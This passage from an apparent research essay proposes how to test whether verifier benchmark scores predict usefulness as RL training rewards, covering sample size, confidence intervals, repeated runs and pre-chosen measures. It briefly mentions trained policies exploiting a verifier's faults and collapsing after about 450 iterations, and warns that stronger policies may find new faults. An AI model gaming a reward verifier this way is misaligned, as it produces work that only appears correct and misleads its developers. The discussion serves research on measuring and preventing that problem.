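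This choice matters more when answers are harder to check. The paper notes that DeepScaleR contains many numerical answers from competitions, which either kind of verifier can usually check. This fits the results of Huang and colleagues, where adding a model to the rules gained 2.3 points on DeepScaleR and 3.6 points on WebInstruct-Verified, a general science dataset on which Math-Verify accepted only 47% of correct responses.

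A benchmark can accurately measure an ability that has little effect on training. For example, a verifier's ability to check formulas and sets makes little difference if almost every answer in the training data is a plain number.

### What a convincing test would need

A study with five verifiers provides little evidence about whether benchmark scores predict usefulness as a training reward, however carefully researchers run it. For an observed correlation of 0.6, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval from −0.60 to 0.97 with five verifiers. With 20 verifiers, the interval is from 0.21 to 0.82, which excludes zero. The verifiers should also come from different makers, because testing 20 versions of CompassVerifier would mostly show whether one training method works.

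Each verifier would need several training runs. Random variation between runs makes any correlation look weaker than it is. If V is the variance of the real differences between verifiers, R is the variance between runs with the same verifier, and each result is the average of *k* runs, then

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(V / (V + R/k))

When V and R are equal, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.57 with one run per verifier and 0.72 with four. Repeated runs would also show whether a collapse like the one Huang and colleagues saw happens every time or only occasionally.

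Researchers should choose their measures before they see any results. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the correlation is 0.6, 0.67 or 0.8 depending on the test. Researchers could also choose between F1, accuracy and Youden's index, between all subjects and mathematics alone, or between the best checkpoint and the last. The last checkpoint seems the better choice, since the best one can hide a later collapse. Zhang's study of weak code tests shows that choosing the main comparison in advance is practical in this field.

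A good design would also include pairs of verifiers with the same accuracy but different errors, such as a strict one and a lenient one, or one with random errors and one that always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer. Differences between the policies trained on them would reveal effects that accuracy doesn't capture. The training runs would have to be long enough for a policy to start exploiting a verifier's faults, which took about 450 iterations in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. The researchers should grade the finished policies with a tool that wasn't used to train any of them.

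Testing twenty verifiers with four runs each would take 80 training runs, which is a lot of compute but feasible with small policies. Malik and colleagues trained with 17 reward models, several under more than one setting. The harder problem is that results from a 3B policy may not apply to a much stronger one, which would write different responses and might find faults in a verifier that the small policy never did.
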